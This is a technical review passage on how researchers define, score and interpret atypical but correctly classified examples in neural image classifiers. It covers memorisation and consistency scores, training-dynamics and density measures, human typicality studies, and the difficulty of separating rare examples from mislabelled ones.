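# What atypical but correctly classified examples reveal about neural network generalisation

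## What makes an example atypical, and what a correct answer on it can mean

An atypical example is an input unlike most others of its class. Trained neural networks classify some of these inputs correctly, and researchers study those correct answers for evidence of how a network generalises, that is, how it comes to give right answers on data outside its training set. Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025), in *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, note that analysis of single examples has mostly dealt with errors. Correct answers deserve the same scrutiny because a network can arrive at one in several ways, some of which have little to do with generalisation.

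### Classification, training and generalisation

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. The classifiers discussed here are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Engineers train a network by running labelled pictures through it and gradually changing the parameters to lower the loss, a number that grows as the outputs depart from the labels. The pictures used for this are the training examples. Engineers keep other pictures, called held-out examples, to test the finished network. CIFAR-10, a dataset used throughout this literature, is split this way. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) describes it as 60,000 images in ten classes, including airplane, bird, horse and ship, with 5,000 training and 1,000 test images per class and objects shown from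 no standard viewpoint. Each image is 32 pixels square.

The test has to use held-out pictures because a network can do well on its training pictures without having learned anything that carries over to new ones. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) points out that standard training typically gets 95 to 100 per cent of the training examples right even where test accuracy is much lower. Training accuracy is high even when the labels are random, and the network can only memorise those labels because they contain no pattern to learn.

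Writers measure generalisation in two ways. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, take the expected error over everything the data source could produce, which a finite test set can only estimate. For Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a model generalises well when the gap between its training error and its test error is small. A network that gets 40 per cent right on both sets has no gap, so it generalises well by the second measure, but it is still a poor classifier. The expected error is more useful for questions about single inputs, since it applies to one picture at a time. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, define an example's consistency score as the chance that a network labels it correctly when it was absent from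 the training data. Averaging this score over all examples, for training sets of a given size, gives ordinary held-out accuracy.

All this assumes that the held-out pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, which makes them in-distribution data. Outside the laboratory, the pictures to be classified often come from a different source. Users may take them in other settings, with other cameras or in another country. This difference from the training data is called a distribution shift, and the new data are called shifted data. *MetaShift* (2022), a dataset for studying distribution shifts, groups pictures of one class by context, such as cats with cars, and provides a measure of the distance between any two groups.

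Suppose a dataset contains several thousand pictures of aeroplanes, nearly all taken from the side, with the fuselage, wing and tail visible. One picture was taken from the end of a runway instead. It shows a pale disc with a windscreen and a wheel below it, and the wings are edge-on and too thin to see at this resolution. Most people would still call it an aeroplane. Suppose a trained network also labels it an aeroplane.

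Pictures of this sort are individually rare and collectively common. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations, groups of similar examples within the class: birds of different species, from different angles, close up or in foliage or in the sky. A few subpopulations supply many pictures each, and a great many supply only one or two. The rare kinds together form the long tail. Feldman's prototype is the Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common kind is proportional to 1/i. Apply it to 5,000 aeroplanes in 500 kinds of view. The commonest view accounts for about 15 per cent of the pictures. The 450 rarest views account for about a third of them, though none has more than about 14 pictures to its name. A network that failed on the whole of that tail would fail on a third of the aeroplanes. ("Head-on" is a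 convenient human name for one such kind. Feldman remarks that subpopulations depend on the representation a learning algorithm uses, and need not match any category a person would pick out.)

### Atypical, hard, ambiguous, mislabelled, or from elsewhere

Researchers have often grouped atypical examples, such as an aeroplane seen head-on, with other kinds of difficult example. Li and colleagues complain that existing work conflates atypical examples with noisy and erroneous ones, and Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, find that researchers use "hardness" to mean several different things.

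The head-on aeroplane is *atypical*. It is correctly labelled and a person can recognise it, but few pictures in the collection resemble it. *The Role of Typicality in Object Classification* (2016) illustrates the idea with birds, where a robin is a highly typical bird and a penguin or an ostrich is not. Atypicality is therefore a relation between a picture and a collection, and Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, stress that it depends on the entire data distribution. In CIFAR-10, for example, a side view can be the uncommon one. Meng and colleagues pick out an aeroplane there that resembles a ship because its direct side view hides the wings, while most of the comparable training aeroplanes appear at an oblique angle.

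Whether an example is atypical also depends on how similarity is measured. A head-on aeroplane against blue sky may be close to hundreds of side views against blue sky in raw pixels, but it is far from all of them in shape. Calling an example atypical therefore tells the reader little without naming the measure. Atypical examples also differ from examples of a rare class. In a dataset with only fifty aeroplanes, a side view is still a typical aeroplane. Li and colleagues keep this class imbalance separate from atypicality within a class.

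An example is *hard for the network* when networks tend to get it wrong, or reach the right answer only late. This depends on the network as much as on the picture. Meng and colleagues show aeroplanes that their network misclassified, although people find them easy and the training data contains plenty of similar pictures. The network had apparently mistaken the contrail for a bird's neck or leg. White cats on grass, in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022), are another hard subpopulation that would be easy for a person. An atypical example can also be easy for the network. A penguin resembles few other birds, but if nothing else in the dataset is upright and black and white, a handful of penguins may be enough to learn from.

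Researchers blur atypicality and hardness when they use one to measure the other. Siddiqui and colleagues, for instance, chose the examples with the lowest consistency scores as their atypical examples. This is a reasonable way to find odd pictures in a large dataset, but it almost rules out by definition the most interesting kind of correct answer, where networks reliably classify an atypical example correctly without training on it.

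An example is *ambiguous* when the picture itself doesn't make the label clear. A dark speck in the sky may be an aeroplane or a bird, and people will disagree about which. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, separate pictures that are easy only once the label is given from pictures that stay ambiguous even then. Someone told that the speck is an aeroplane may then make out a tail, but if the speck is smaller, knowing the label won't help. Liu (2024), in *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection*, presents a picture for which neither "human" nor "horse" is an accurate label, and classes it as atypical. It may well be atypical, but it has no correct answer because neither label fits.

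A *mislabelled* example has the wrong label, but it need not be atypical. An ordinary side view of an aeroplane labelled "ship" is mislabelled but typical. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (2021) contrasts an unusual horse with a horse labelled "donkey". More pictures of unusual horses would help a network recognise the unusual horse, but no amount of extra data would make the donkey label right. Some labelling errors are more likely than others. Seedat and colleagues observe that a car is more likely to be labelled as a truck than as a dog. Because scoring compares the network's output with the label, a network that outputs "ship" for the mislabelled aeroplane is counted as correct, even though the image shows an aeroplane.

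Finally, an example may come *from another distribution*. Seedat and colleagues give the case of dogs and cats in a dataset of digits; an engineer's blueprint among photographs of aeroplanes would also qualify. They include milder departures too, such as added noise or pixelation. By their definition, the original source could have produced an atypical example, even if rarely, but could not have produced one from another distribution. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows exactly what a web scrape might have returned, and a finite sample cannot show that the chance of some picture was zero rather than tiny.

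Shifted data can also consist of familiar kinds of images in different proportions. For example, a camera fixed at the end of a runway records aeroplanes head-on. Each image could have appeared in the original dataset, but the collection is shifted because a view that was rare there is now the usual one.

Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that the five descriptions can overlap. The head-on aeroplane might be hard because it is atypical, and it might also be mislabelled as "truck".

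### How a network can come to be right

The meaning of the correct answer on the head-on aeroplane depends on whether the picture was in the training set. It also depends on how other networks classify the picture when they are trained the same way, but from a different random start or on a slightly different selection of data.

Networks classify some atypical training examples correctly even when researchers leave them out of training. The memorisation score of such an example, which is how much likelier the correct answer becomes when the example is in the training set, is near zero. The network has learned enough from the other pictures to generalise to an unusual input. A correct answer on a training example can't show this by itself, so researchers have to retrain without the example. Even this test can mislead if the dataset contains two nearly identical photos. When one is removed,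 the network still classifies it correctly because it has memorised the other, and the low score can be mistaken for evidence of generalisation.

Retraining may instead show that the network classifies the aeroplane correctly only when that picture is in its training set. Feldman calls such a label memorised. The correct answer is then evidence that the network can store an exception, and it might have stored "ship" just as readily if the picture had been labelled "ship". Usynin and colleagues make the more general point that, during training, useful examples of rare subpopulations look statistically the same as mislabelled ones.

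Memorising an example may still be useful. One memorised head-on aeroplane may help the network classify the next. Feldman and Zhang call this effect influence: the change in the chance of a correct answer on another example when this one is in the training set. The value of a memorised example therefore has to be measured on other examples. Memorisation also comes in degrees. If including the picture raises the chance of classifying it correctly from 30 per cent to 100, the rest of the data was already helping the network to classify it. *Memorization in deep learning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats learning common patterns and memorising particulars as two parts of how networks learn, not as rival accounts.

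If the picture is instead in the test set and the network classifies it correctly in every training run, luck is very unlikely to be the reason, and the network cannot have memorised a picture it never trained on. Something in the training data is reliably enough for the network to get it right, and what this shows about generalisation depends on what that something is. The network may recognise the windscreen and the undercarriage, which would be impressive. Or the training set may contain a dozen other head-on aeroplanes, in which case the picture is less atypical than it looked. It may even contain a near copy. Meng and colleagues found test images that people struggle with but that have very similar neighbours in the training data, and they interpret confident correct answers on these images as overfitting.

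The network may also be relying on the sky, since aeroplanes in photographs tend to have sky behind them. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) describes one in a task of telling CIFAR-10 horses from aeroplanes, where the exceptions were horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. The paper concluded that the model relied on the background. If the head-on aeroplane has blue sky behind it, such a rule favours the correct answer in every run, and its consistency score could be perfect. The answer may well change if the same aeroplane is in front of a wood. Agreement between runs shows that the correct answer is not an accident, but the network may still be relying on a spurious correlation.

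The network may also get a held-out example right by chance. A finished network normally gives the same answer to the same picture each time, so the chance enters earlier, through the random parameter values at the start of training and the selection of training examples. Baldock and colleagues note that some predictions depend strongly on both. If three networks in ten labelled the head-on aeroplane correctly, a researcher who trained one of those three would see a success on a difficult case, but most repeat runs would fail to reproduce it. Blind guessing among ten equally likely classes would succeed one time in ten. The risk of being misled is greatest when someone trains a single network and then collects the atypical examples it got right, because this selects for lucky hits. Meng and colleagues label correct answers on images that are difficult both for people and by their measure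 of the data "likely a lucky guess or overfitting", and with one network there is often no way to tell which.

When a network classifies an atypical example correctly, it may have learned features that extend to rare members of the class, memorised rare members individually and drawn some benefit from them on other examples, or relied on the background. Researchers can investigate these explanations by retraining the network with and without particular examples. Another question is whether correct answers on atypical examples predict accuracy on shifted data. There is more reason to expect this with the runway camera, because the shift there consists of more pictures of a kind the network already classifies correctly. Fog or a new camera sensor changes the pictures in ways that a clear head-on view doesn't test. To find out how closely accuracy on atypical examples is related to accuracy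 on shifted data, researchers have to compare many networks on both.

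## Methods for finding atypical examples

Researchers find atypical examples by computing a score for every picture and looking at one end of the ranking, because large datasets are impractical to search by eye. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has over a million. The most direct scores come from training thousands of networks. Other scores take less computation because they use the record of a single training run, or only a finished network. Their inventors usually defend them by showing how well they agree with the most direct scores.

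### Training many networks on random subsets

The memorisation score is a difference between two probabilities. For training example i, with picture xᵢ and label yᵢ, in a dataset S, Feldman's definition is

mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without i]

Here h is a trained network, and the probabilities cover everything random in training, such as the initial parameter values. A score of 1 means that networks always label the picture correctly when they have trained on it and never when they haven't. Influence is the same subtraction with a different picture under test:

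infl(i, j) = Pr[h(xⱼ) = yⱼ, with h trained on S] − Pr[h(xⱼ) = yⱼ, with h trained on S without i]

An example's memorisation score is therefore its influence on itself.

The obvious way to estimate the score is to delete picture i, train a batch of networks on the rest, and measure the proportion that still label it correctly. Over k runs, this proportion has a standard error of at most 1/(2√k), so reducing the error to σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs. That is feasible for one picture, but every network in the batch has trained on all the other pictures, so the batch gives no information about how networks would label any of those if it were missing. Each picture therefore needs its own batch, which takes on the order of n/σ² runs for n pictures. For 50,000 pictures and an error of 0.1, this is on the order of five million runs.

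Feldman and Zhang avoided this by leaving out many examples at once. They trained each network on a random 70 per cent of the data. With 50,000 pictures, each run shows how a network labels 35,000 pictures it has trained on and 15,000 it hasn't. After 4,000 runs, each picture has about 2,800 results from networks that trained on it and 1,200 from networks that didn't. The estimate is the proportion correct in the first group minus the proportion correct in the second. These counts don't depend on the size of the dataset, n, so about 1/σ² runs are enough for all the pictures together.

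Their proof bounds the expected squared error by 1/(pt) + 1/((1 − p)t), plus a term that shrinks exponentially. Here t is the number of runs, and p is the smaller of the fraction of the data included in each subset and the fraction left out. For p = 0.3 and t = 4,000, the bound on the root-mean-square error is about 0.035. The usual formula for the standard error of a difference between two proportions gives at most 0.017.

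This invented table uses ten runs to show the arithmetic. Picture A, a head-on aeroplane, and picture B, a side view, are from the training data. Picture C is another head-on aeroplane that is always held out.

| Run | A in subset? | Label given to A | B in subset? | Label given to B | Label given to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | aeroplane | yes | aeroplane | aeroplane |
| 2 | yes | aeroplane | no | aeroplane | aeroplane |
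| 3 | no | bird | yes | aeroplane | ship |
| 4 | yes | aeroplane | yes | aeroplane | bird |
| 5 | yes | aeroplane | yes | aeroplane | aeroplane |
| 6 | no | aeroplane | yes | aeroplane | aeroplane |
| 7 | yes | aeroplane | no | aeroplane | aeroplane |
| 8 | yes | aeroplane | yes | aeroplane | ship |
| 9 | no | truck | yes | aeroplane | bird |
| 10 | yes | aeroplane | no | aeroplane | aeroplane |

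All seven networks trained on A label it correctly, as does one of the three trained without it, so A's memorisation score is 7/7 − 1/3, or 0.67. The same ten runs give B a score of 7/7 − 3/3 = 0. A's influence on C is the share of runs with A that label C correctly (five out of seven) minus the share of runs without A that do (one out of three). The difference is 0.38, which suggests that training on one head-on aeroplane helps networks classify the other. But B's influence on C is 3/7 − 3/3 = −0.57, which would mean that training on an ordinary side view makes networks much worse at classifying C. This result is noise, because only three runs left B out and all three happened to label C correctly.

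This noise is a bigger problem for influence than for memorisation, because there are far more influence scores to estimate. CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test pictures, which make 500 million pairs, so even a low error rate will produce some false positives. Feldman and Zhang kept a pair only if both pictures had the same label, the training picture's memorisation score was at least 0.25 and its influence on the test picture was at least 0.15. They then repeated the selection with fresh runs. Two sets of 2,000 runs gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82 per cent of the pairs from each set of runs were also selected by the other.

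The subset method gives an example's average memorisation score in a random 70 per cent of the data, which differs slightly from the original definition. For instance, two nearly identical pictures each score close to zero by the exact definition. A random subset containing one of them lacks the other three times in ten, so the estimate is about 0.3 if nothing else in the dataset helps the model classify either. Larger subsets would bring the estimate closer to the definition, but fewer runs would then leave out any given picture.

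This still takes a lot of computation. Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 networks for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Based on the training times they give, this would take nearly two years on a single graphics processor for CIFAR-100 and roughly ninety years for ImageNet. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) uses only 250 networks, each trained on half the data, and reports a variance below 0.016. A variance of 0.016 is a standard deviation of nearly 0.13. Scores with errors of that size can sort examples into broad bands, but they don't reliably identify the few most memorised examples.

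Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut, which failed. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. This was 720 times faster than the full method, but it found only 38 training examples with memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 by the full method. The earlier layers had already fitted every picture during the original training, so leaving a picture out when retraining the last layer removed very little of its influence.

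Examples with memorisation scores near 0 mostly look typical. Those near 1 are a mixture of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled pictures. This mixture is to be expected from the formula, since a high score means only that the other data don't lead a network to the given label.

The consistency score uses only the networks that haven't trained on the example being scored. Jiang and colleagues start from a consistency profile, which gives the chance that a network classifies an example correctly after training on n other examples, for each n. They expect networks to recognise a generic chair after training on only a few examples, but say networks may misclassify a throne made of swords even when n is large. The score is the average of the profile over n.

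Estimating each point of each profile separately for CIFAR-10 would have required training more than two trillion networks, so Jiang and colleagues also reused each network for all the pictures it hadn't trained on. They trained 2,000 networks at each subset size from 10 to 90 per cent of the data. Averaging across sizes helps because no single size separates the whole range of examples well. Networks trained on small subsets misclassify nearly all the harder examples, while those trained on large subsets correctly classify nearly all the easier ones. For ImageNet, they had enough compute for only one size, 70 per cent.

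At a fixed subset size, the consistency score is the second term of the memorisation estimate. Networks nearly always fit their training examples, so the first term is close to 1 and the memorisation score is about one minus the consistency score. In the toy table, A's consistency score is 1/3 and its memorisation score is 2/3. This relation fails when networks don't fit the example. If they labelled A correctly only 60 per cent of the time after training on it, its consistency score would still be 1/3, but its memorisation score would be 0.6 − 1/3, or about 0.27. A held-out picture such as C has no memorisation score, but its consistency score is easy to compute. Networks classified C correctly six times out of ten, so its score is 0.6.

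Jiang and colleagues found that the examples with the lowest consistency scores included mislabelled pictures, ambiguous ones, and objects in an unusual state, such as a burning forest and a fallen bottle. Some examples still scored below chance when networks trained on 90 per cent of the data. With more data, the networks applied the usual pattern more confidently, but it gave the wrong answer for these examples. Jiang and colleagues compare this to children who start saying "goed" once they have learned the regular past tense.

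### The record of one training run

Training usually takes many complete passes through the data, called epochs. A network tends to classify typical examples correctly within the first few epochs, because many similar images push its parameters in the same direction. An atypical example has few similar images, so the network tends to classify it correctly only later. How early the network classifies an example correctly can therefore serve as a score of how typical it is, and recording this adds almost no computation to training.

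Jiang and colleagues tested several versions of this idea on CIFAR-10. The best was the probability the network gave to the correct label, averaged over training so far. Its rank correlation with the consistency score reached about 0.9, where 1 means that the two scores put the examples in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The two scores could have differed more, because learning speed is measured on pictures the network is training on and the consistency score on pictures it has never trained on. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) describes a similar measure, the cumulative sample loss, which averages an example's loss over all epochs and is used as a proxy for the memorisation score.

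Researchers can also use the record to count forgetting events. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, define a forgetting event as a change from a correct label to an incorrect one during training. Suppose that over ten epochs the network labels the head-on aeroplane wrong, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, right, right, right. It has forgotten the picture twice and labelled it correctly from the eighth epoch on. A picture that the network never gets right can't be forgotten, so its count is zero, the same as for the easiest picture in the dataset, unless the researcher treats such cases separately. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, the forgetting count tracked the consistency score slightly less well than average confidence did, and needed more epochs to reach its best.

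The variance of gradients measures how much the pixels a network relies on for a picture change during training. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker, in *Estimating Example Difficulty using Variance of Gradients* (2022), save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at several points in training. At each checkpoint they compute how much a small change to each pixel would alter the network's raw score for the picture's class. Averaging over the three colour channels leaves one number per pixel, or a 32 by 32 grid for a CIFAR picture. They then take the standard deviation of each pixel's number across checkpoints (despite the method's name, the formula includes a square root), average this over all the pixels, and standardise the result within the class.

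Three checkpoints are enough for a stable ranking, and the method also works on unlabelled pictures if the predicted class replaces the true one. High scores go to pictures with cluttered backgrounds, partly hidden objects, heavy blur or unusual viewpoints, such as shots from above and extreme close-ups. Low scores go to centred objects on plain backgrounds. The score may therefore not pick out the head-on aeroplane, which has an unusual shape but may have only sky behind it. The choice of checkpoints also matters, because the ranking is reversed in the first three epochs. Pictures the network gets right more often then score highest, because the easy examples are the ones changing the network at that stage.

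Prediction depth, from Baldock and colleagues, tracks a picture through the layers of the network rather than the epochs of training. Each layer turns the picture into a list of numbers, called its representation. At each layer, the researcher finds the training examples with the most similar representations and takes a vote among their labels. The prediction depth is the earliest layer from which the vote always matches the network's final answer. The vote may settle early for an ordinary side view of an aeroplane, but for a head-on view it might favour "bird" for several layers and settle on "aeroplane" only near the end. Researchers compute prediction depth on a network that has already finished training, though Kwok and colleagues note that it correlates well with how late in training a network learns the example.

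### A finished network

The simplest measure of atypicality is a picture's distance from others of its class, but this hardly works with raw pixels. The best pixel-based score that Jiang and colleagues tried had a rank correlation with the consistency score of only 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on CIFAR-100. Pixel distance depends heavily on features such as strong silhouettes, and two photographs of the same aeroplane can differ in nearly every pixel if the light has changed.

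Distances between internal representations work better. Researchers usually take these representations from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. The most successful version in Jiang and colleagues' comparison also uses labels. It adds up a picture's similarity to every other picture, counting similarity to its own class as positive and to other classes as negative. A head-on picture of an aeroplane therefore scores low if its close neighbours are mostly pictures of birds, even if there are many of them.

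Yuksekgonul, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*, use density instead of distance. They define the atypicality of a picture x as

a(x) = −max over classes y of log P(x | y)

The score measures how surprising a picture is under the class that makes it least surprising. To estimate the probabilities, Yuksekgonul and colleagues pass the training data through the network, collect the penultimate-layer representations, and fit a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to each class. The Gaussians have different centres but the same shape, so the score amounts to the squared distance to the nearest class centre, with directions in which the data vary a lot counting for less. The calculation takes little enough computation to run on an ordinary processor. For a language model, they use the negative log of the probability that the model gives to the prompt.

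The formula takes the maximum over all classes, so an aeroplane whose representation lies in the middle of the bird cluster counts as typical, even though it is very unlike other aeroplanes. The density under the true label is better suited to finding pictures that are unlike most of their own class. The formula also uses a single Gaussian per class, which assumes that each class forms one cluster that thins out towards its edges. If a class has a second, smaller cluster some way off, every picture in that cluster gets a high atypicality score, however many there are.

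Any score from the penultimate layer has a further weakness on training data. Feldman and Zhang concluded from their failed shortcut that training moves the representations of memorised examples close to those of the rest of their class. A memorised picture of a head-on aeroplane may therefore end up among the side views and look typical. The effect can't be total, because Jiang and colleagues found that label-weighted density still predicted the consistency score long after training had converged. But density is safer for held-out pictures, because the network hasn't trained on them.

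Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, test how much noise a trained network can withstand before its answer changes. They add random noise to the numbers passing between layers and run the same picture through many times. The noise level at which the network gives its original answer in half of the runs or fewer is called the escape noise. The network still labelled a typical CIFAR-10 horse as a horse under noise that made it label an atypical one as a bird or an aeroplane.

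### Asking people

All these scores depend on a network, so agreement among them could reflect properties the networks share as much as properties of the pictures. Human judgement provides an independent check. In one approach, the experimenter flashes a picture on a screen for a fraction of a second and lengthens the exposure until most people name it correctly. The exposure time needed measures how difficult the picture is for people, which is related to atypicality but not the same. For example, an ordinary side view of an aeroplane could need a long exposure because the aeroplane is tiny.

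In *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) asked people directly about typicality. They showed online workers grids of nine pictures from a single class and asked them to pick either the best or the worst example. The 400 workers assessed more than 100,000 images from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They agreed much more about bad examples than good ones. When 50 of them looked at identical grids, 80 per cent agreed on the worst picture but only 27 per cent on the best, compared with 11 per cent expected from random choice. The stronger agreement on bad examples helps researchers who study atypical examples, though a picture can be the "worst" of nine because it is blurred or mislabelled.

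### How far the scores agree

Carlini and colleagues ran this study to check five measures of how well a dataset represents an example:

- the smallest change to the pixels that makes the network change its answer
- how far the network's output on a training example moves when training continues on other data without it
- how closely several networks of different sizes, trained on different subsets, agree with one another
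- how confident those networks are on average
- how much noise training can tolerate before networks stop labelling the example correctly

The last measure uses differentially private training, which limits the effect of any single example and adds noise so that a network can't memorise small groups. All five measures correlated strongly with one another on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and each correlated with the workers' choices.

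The disagreements between scores helped distinguish two kinds of example. Networks classified some Fashion-MNIST "shirts" confidently and unanimously, but a small perturbation was enough to change the answer, and private training couldn't learn them. They included shirts that looked like dresses or shorts, and Carlini and colleagues call such pictures memorised exceptions. Other examples, called uncommon submodes, scored well on everything except private training. In MNIST they included every 1 written with serifs, a small and consistent group that networks learn easily unless the noise added in private training obscures it. Networks probably reach correct answers on serif 1s and dress-like shirts in different ways, and a ranking by any one score would not separate the two groups.

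Carlini and colleagues chose their five measures partly for stability, which should make agreement more likely. They dropped one based on the size of gradients because it varied from network to network, and another based on when a network learns each example because different architectures (network designs) gave different orders. The second rejection appears to conflict with the rank correlation of 0.9 that Jiang and colleagues later found for learning speed. The two findings may be compatible, since the 0.9 comes from averaging confidence over training on one dataset, and a single moment of learning is a noisier measurement. The apparent conflict is still a reason to check a learning-speed ranking from one architecture before using it for another.

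Kwok and colleagues measured how noisy such scores are by training 40 copies of one small network on CIFAR-10 and comparing a range of scores, mostly ones computed from a single run. The scores correlated well with one another, and a single underlying dimension accounted for most of their variation. The rankings of individual pictures were much less reliable. When a score was averaged over five runs and then over another five, the typical picture's rank changed by 1,500 to 5,000 places, or 3 to 10 per cent of the dataset. Harder examples generally varied most. Architecture also affected the scores, and those of eight carefully chosen pictures were enough to tell two network families apart. Whether a particular picture counts as atypical can therefore depend on which network produced the score, even when the overall ranking is similar.

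Recent comparisons have mostly used the Feldman and Zhang memorisation scores as the reference. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) cites a 2022 result that EL2N scores have a rank correlation of 0.78 with memorisation. EL2N measures the gap between a network's output probabilities and the correct label, usually early in training. Ren and colleagues report that escape noise correlates strongly with both the memorisation and consistency scores on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

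The most useful of these comparisons also covers the far end of the ranking. In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential*, Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar (2026) took one network that had fitted all of CIFAR-100 and compared several scores computed from the finished network with the memorisation scores. Familiar scores, such as the loss and the margin between the top two classes, had rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.66 in absolute value. A new geometric score, which measures how well a picture's own class covers the area around it relative to how well the whole dataset does, reached 0.76. They then checked how many of the 500 most memorised examples each score would flag. The familiar scores flagged 18 or 19, and the best version of the new score flagged 88, or 17.6 per cent. Picking 500 pictures at random would find about five.

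A score can rank 50,000 pictures fairly well and still miss most of the extreme cases, because the rank correlation depends mainly on the many ordinary examples. A network that has fitted all its training data also has a small loss on nearly every training picture, atypical or not. Some of the mismatch may be arbitrary, because if many examples have memorisation scores close to 1, estimation error partly determines which of them make the top 500. Even so, finding the most atypical training examples, and not just a group that contains more of them than usual, still largely requires repeated training.

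*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) raises a different doubt, about whether the memorisation score measures memorisation at all. The paper measures how well a network can learn a random label for each picture, which it can do only by memorising. Averaged over 50 runs, this measure had almost no correlation with the memorisation score (r = 0.08). One reason the paper gives is that near-duplicates have low memorisation scores even if the network has memorised them.

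The objection is fair if the aim is to find out what a network has stored. It matters less in the search for atypical examples, where it is useful to know whether networks trained on the rest of the data predict the right label. The memorisation score measures this fairly directly.

### Keeping the examples the network gets right

A score produces a list of atypical candidates. The second step is to keep the ones the network labels correctly. This step works very differently for training and held-out examples.

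Discarding misclassified examples removes almost nothing from the training data, because networks fit nearly all of it. The researcher has to judge each example by the runs that left it out of training. In the toy table, runs 3, 6 and 9 left out picture A, and one of them classified it correctly.

Choosing candidates by high memorisation or slow learning, like choosing them by low consistency scores, leaves few or no examples that can pass this test. A score that doesn't depend on correct answers avoids this problem. Two options are human judgement and density under the true label, preferably measured in the representation of a separate network that hasn't trained on the picture.

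Held-out examples are simpler, since any correct answer comes from a network that never trained on the picture. However, they can't be scored by memorisation, forgetting or learning speed, which exist only for training examples. Carlini and colleagues' retraining measure had the same restriction, so they scored the test pictures by training on the test set. This is acceptable for listing atypical examples, provided that the classifications come from networks that did not train on those pictures.

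The main danger in filtering held-out examples is keeping those that a network classified correctly by luck. If each of 1,000 atypical test pictures has a 30 per cent chance of being classified correctly by a freshly trained network, one network will get about 300 right, but a second, trained from a different random start, will get only about 90 of those 300 right. If the researcher trains ten networks and keeps only the pictures that at least nine classify correctly, the chance of keeping at least one of the 1,000 is about one in seven.

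## Separating rare examples from mislabelled and ambiguous ones

Training several networks guards against lucky answers but not against wrong labels. If a picture of a bird is labelled "aeroplane" and all ten networks answer "aeroplane", all ten answers count as correct and the picture passes every test of consistency.

Label errors can be rare in a test set but common among its atypical examples. Suppose that 300 of 10,000 test pictures are mislabelled, and that 210 of these are among the 1,000 most atypical. Errors then make up 3 per cent of the test set but 21 per cent of the atypical group. A network that is right on 40 per cent of the 790 correctly labelled atypical pictures gets 316 of them. If it also agrees with 15 per cent of the 210 wrong labels, that adds about 32 more, so about 9 per cent of the atypical answers scored as correct are actually wrong. For a weaker network that is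 right on only 10 per cent of the correctly labelled pictures but agrees with as many wrong labels, the proportion is more than a quarter.

### Why the scores mix them together

Like the memorisation score, most atypicality scores measure how little support a picture's label gets from the rest of the data. A head-on view of an aeroplane gets little support because few pictures resemble it, and a side view of an aeroplane labelled "ship" gets little because the many pictures that resemble it have a different label. This makes rare and mislabelled examples hard to separate, even with newer scores. Escape noise, the measure from Ren and colleagues, also falls on average as the share of random labels in the training data rises.

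George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, describe when the data alone are enough to tell whether an example is mislabelled or ambiguous. They call an example mislabelled if the true probability of its label, given the picture, is below a chosen threshold. If many similar pictures share one label, a different label is almost certainly an error, as with the side view labelled "ship". If many similar pictures divide evenly between two labels, as specks in the sky might between "bird" and "aeroplane", the pictures are ambiguous and neither label is an error. It is harder to tell when there are only a few similar pictures. If two head-on views are labelled "aeroplane" and a third is labelled "bird", the third may be mislabelled, all three may be ambiguous, or the boundary between the classes may run between them. Most atypical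 examples have few similar pictures, so researchers need other information to judge their labels.

Seedat and colleagues measured how well 13 scores detect eight kinds of difficulty, which they created artificially in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The scores detected randomly assigned wrong labels much more easily than plausible wrong labels, such as "truck" for a car, and more easily than atypical pictures. No score could reveal which kind of difficulty a dataset contained. The researchers made the atypical pictures by shifting or magnifying ordinary ones, so the scores may perform differently on naturally rare pictures.

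### Two kinds of tail

The long tail of a dataset contains both valid rare examples and noise, and more data helps a network learn only the rare examples. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* uses this difference to tell them apart. D'souza and colleagues built versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which 20 per cent of the pictures had shuffled labels, 20 per cent were atypical and 60 per cent were typical. In one version, the atypical pictures were those with the lowest consistency scores. In another, they were randomly chosen pictures that appeared once, while the typical ones appeared twice. The researchers then tracked the probability the network gave to each picture's label during training.

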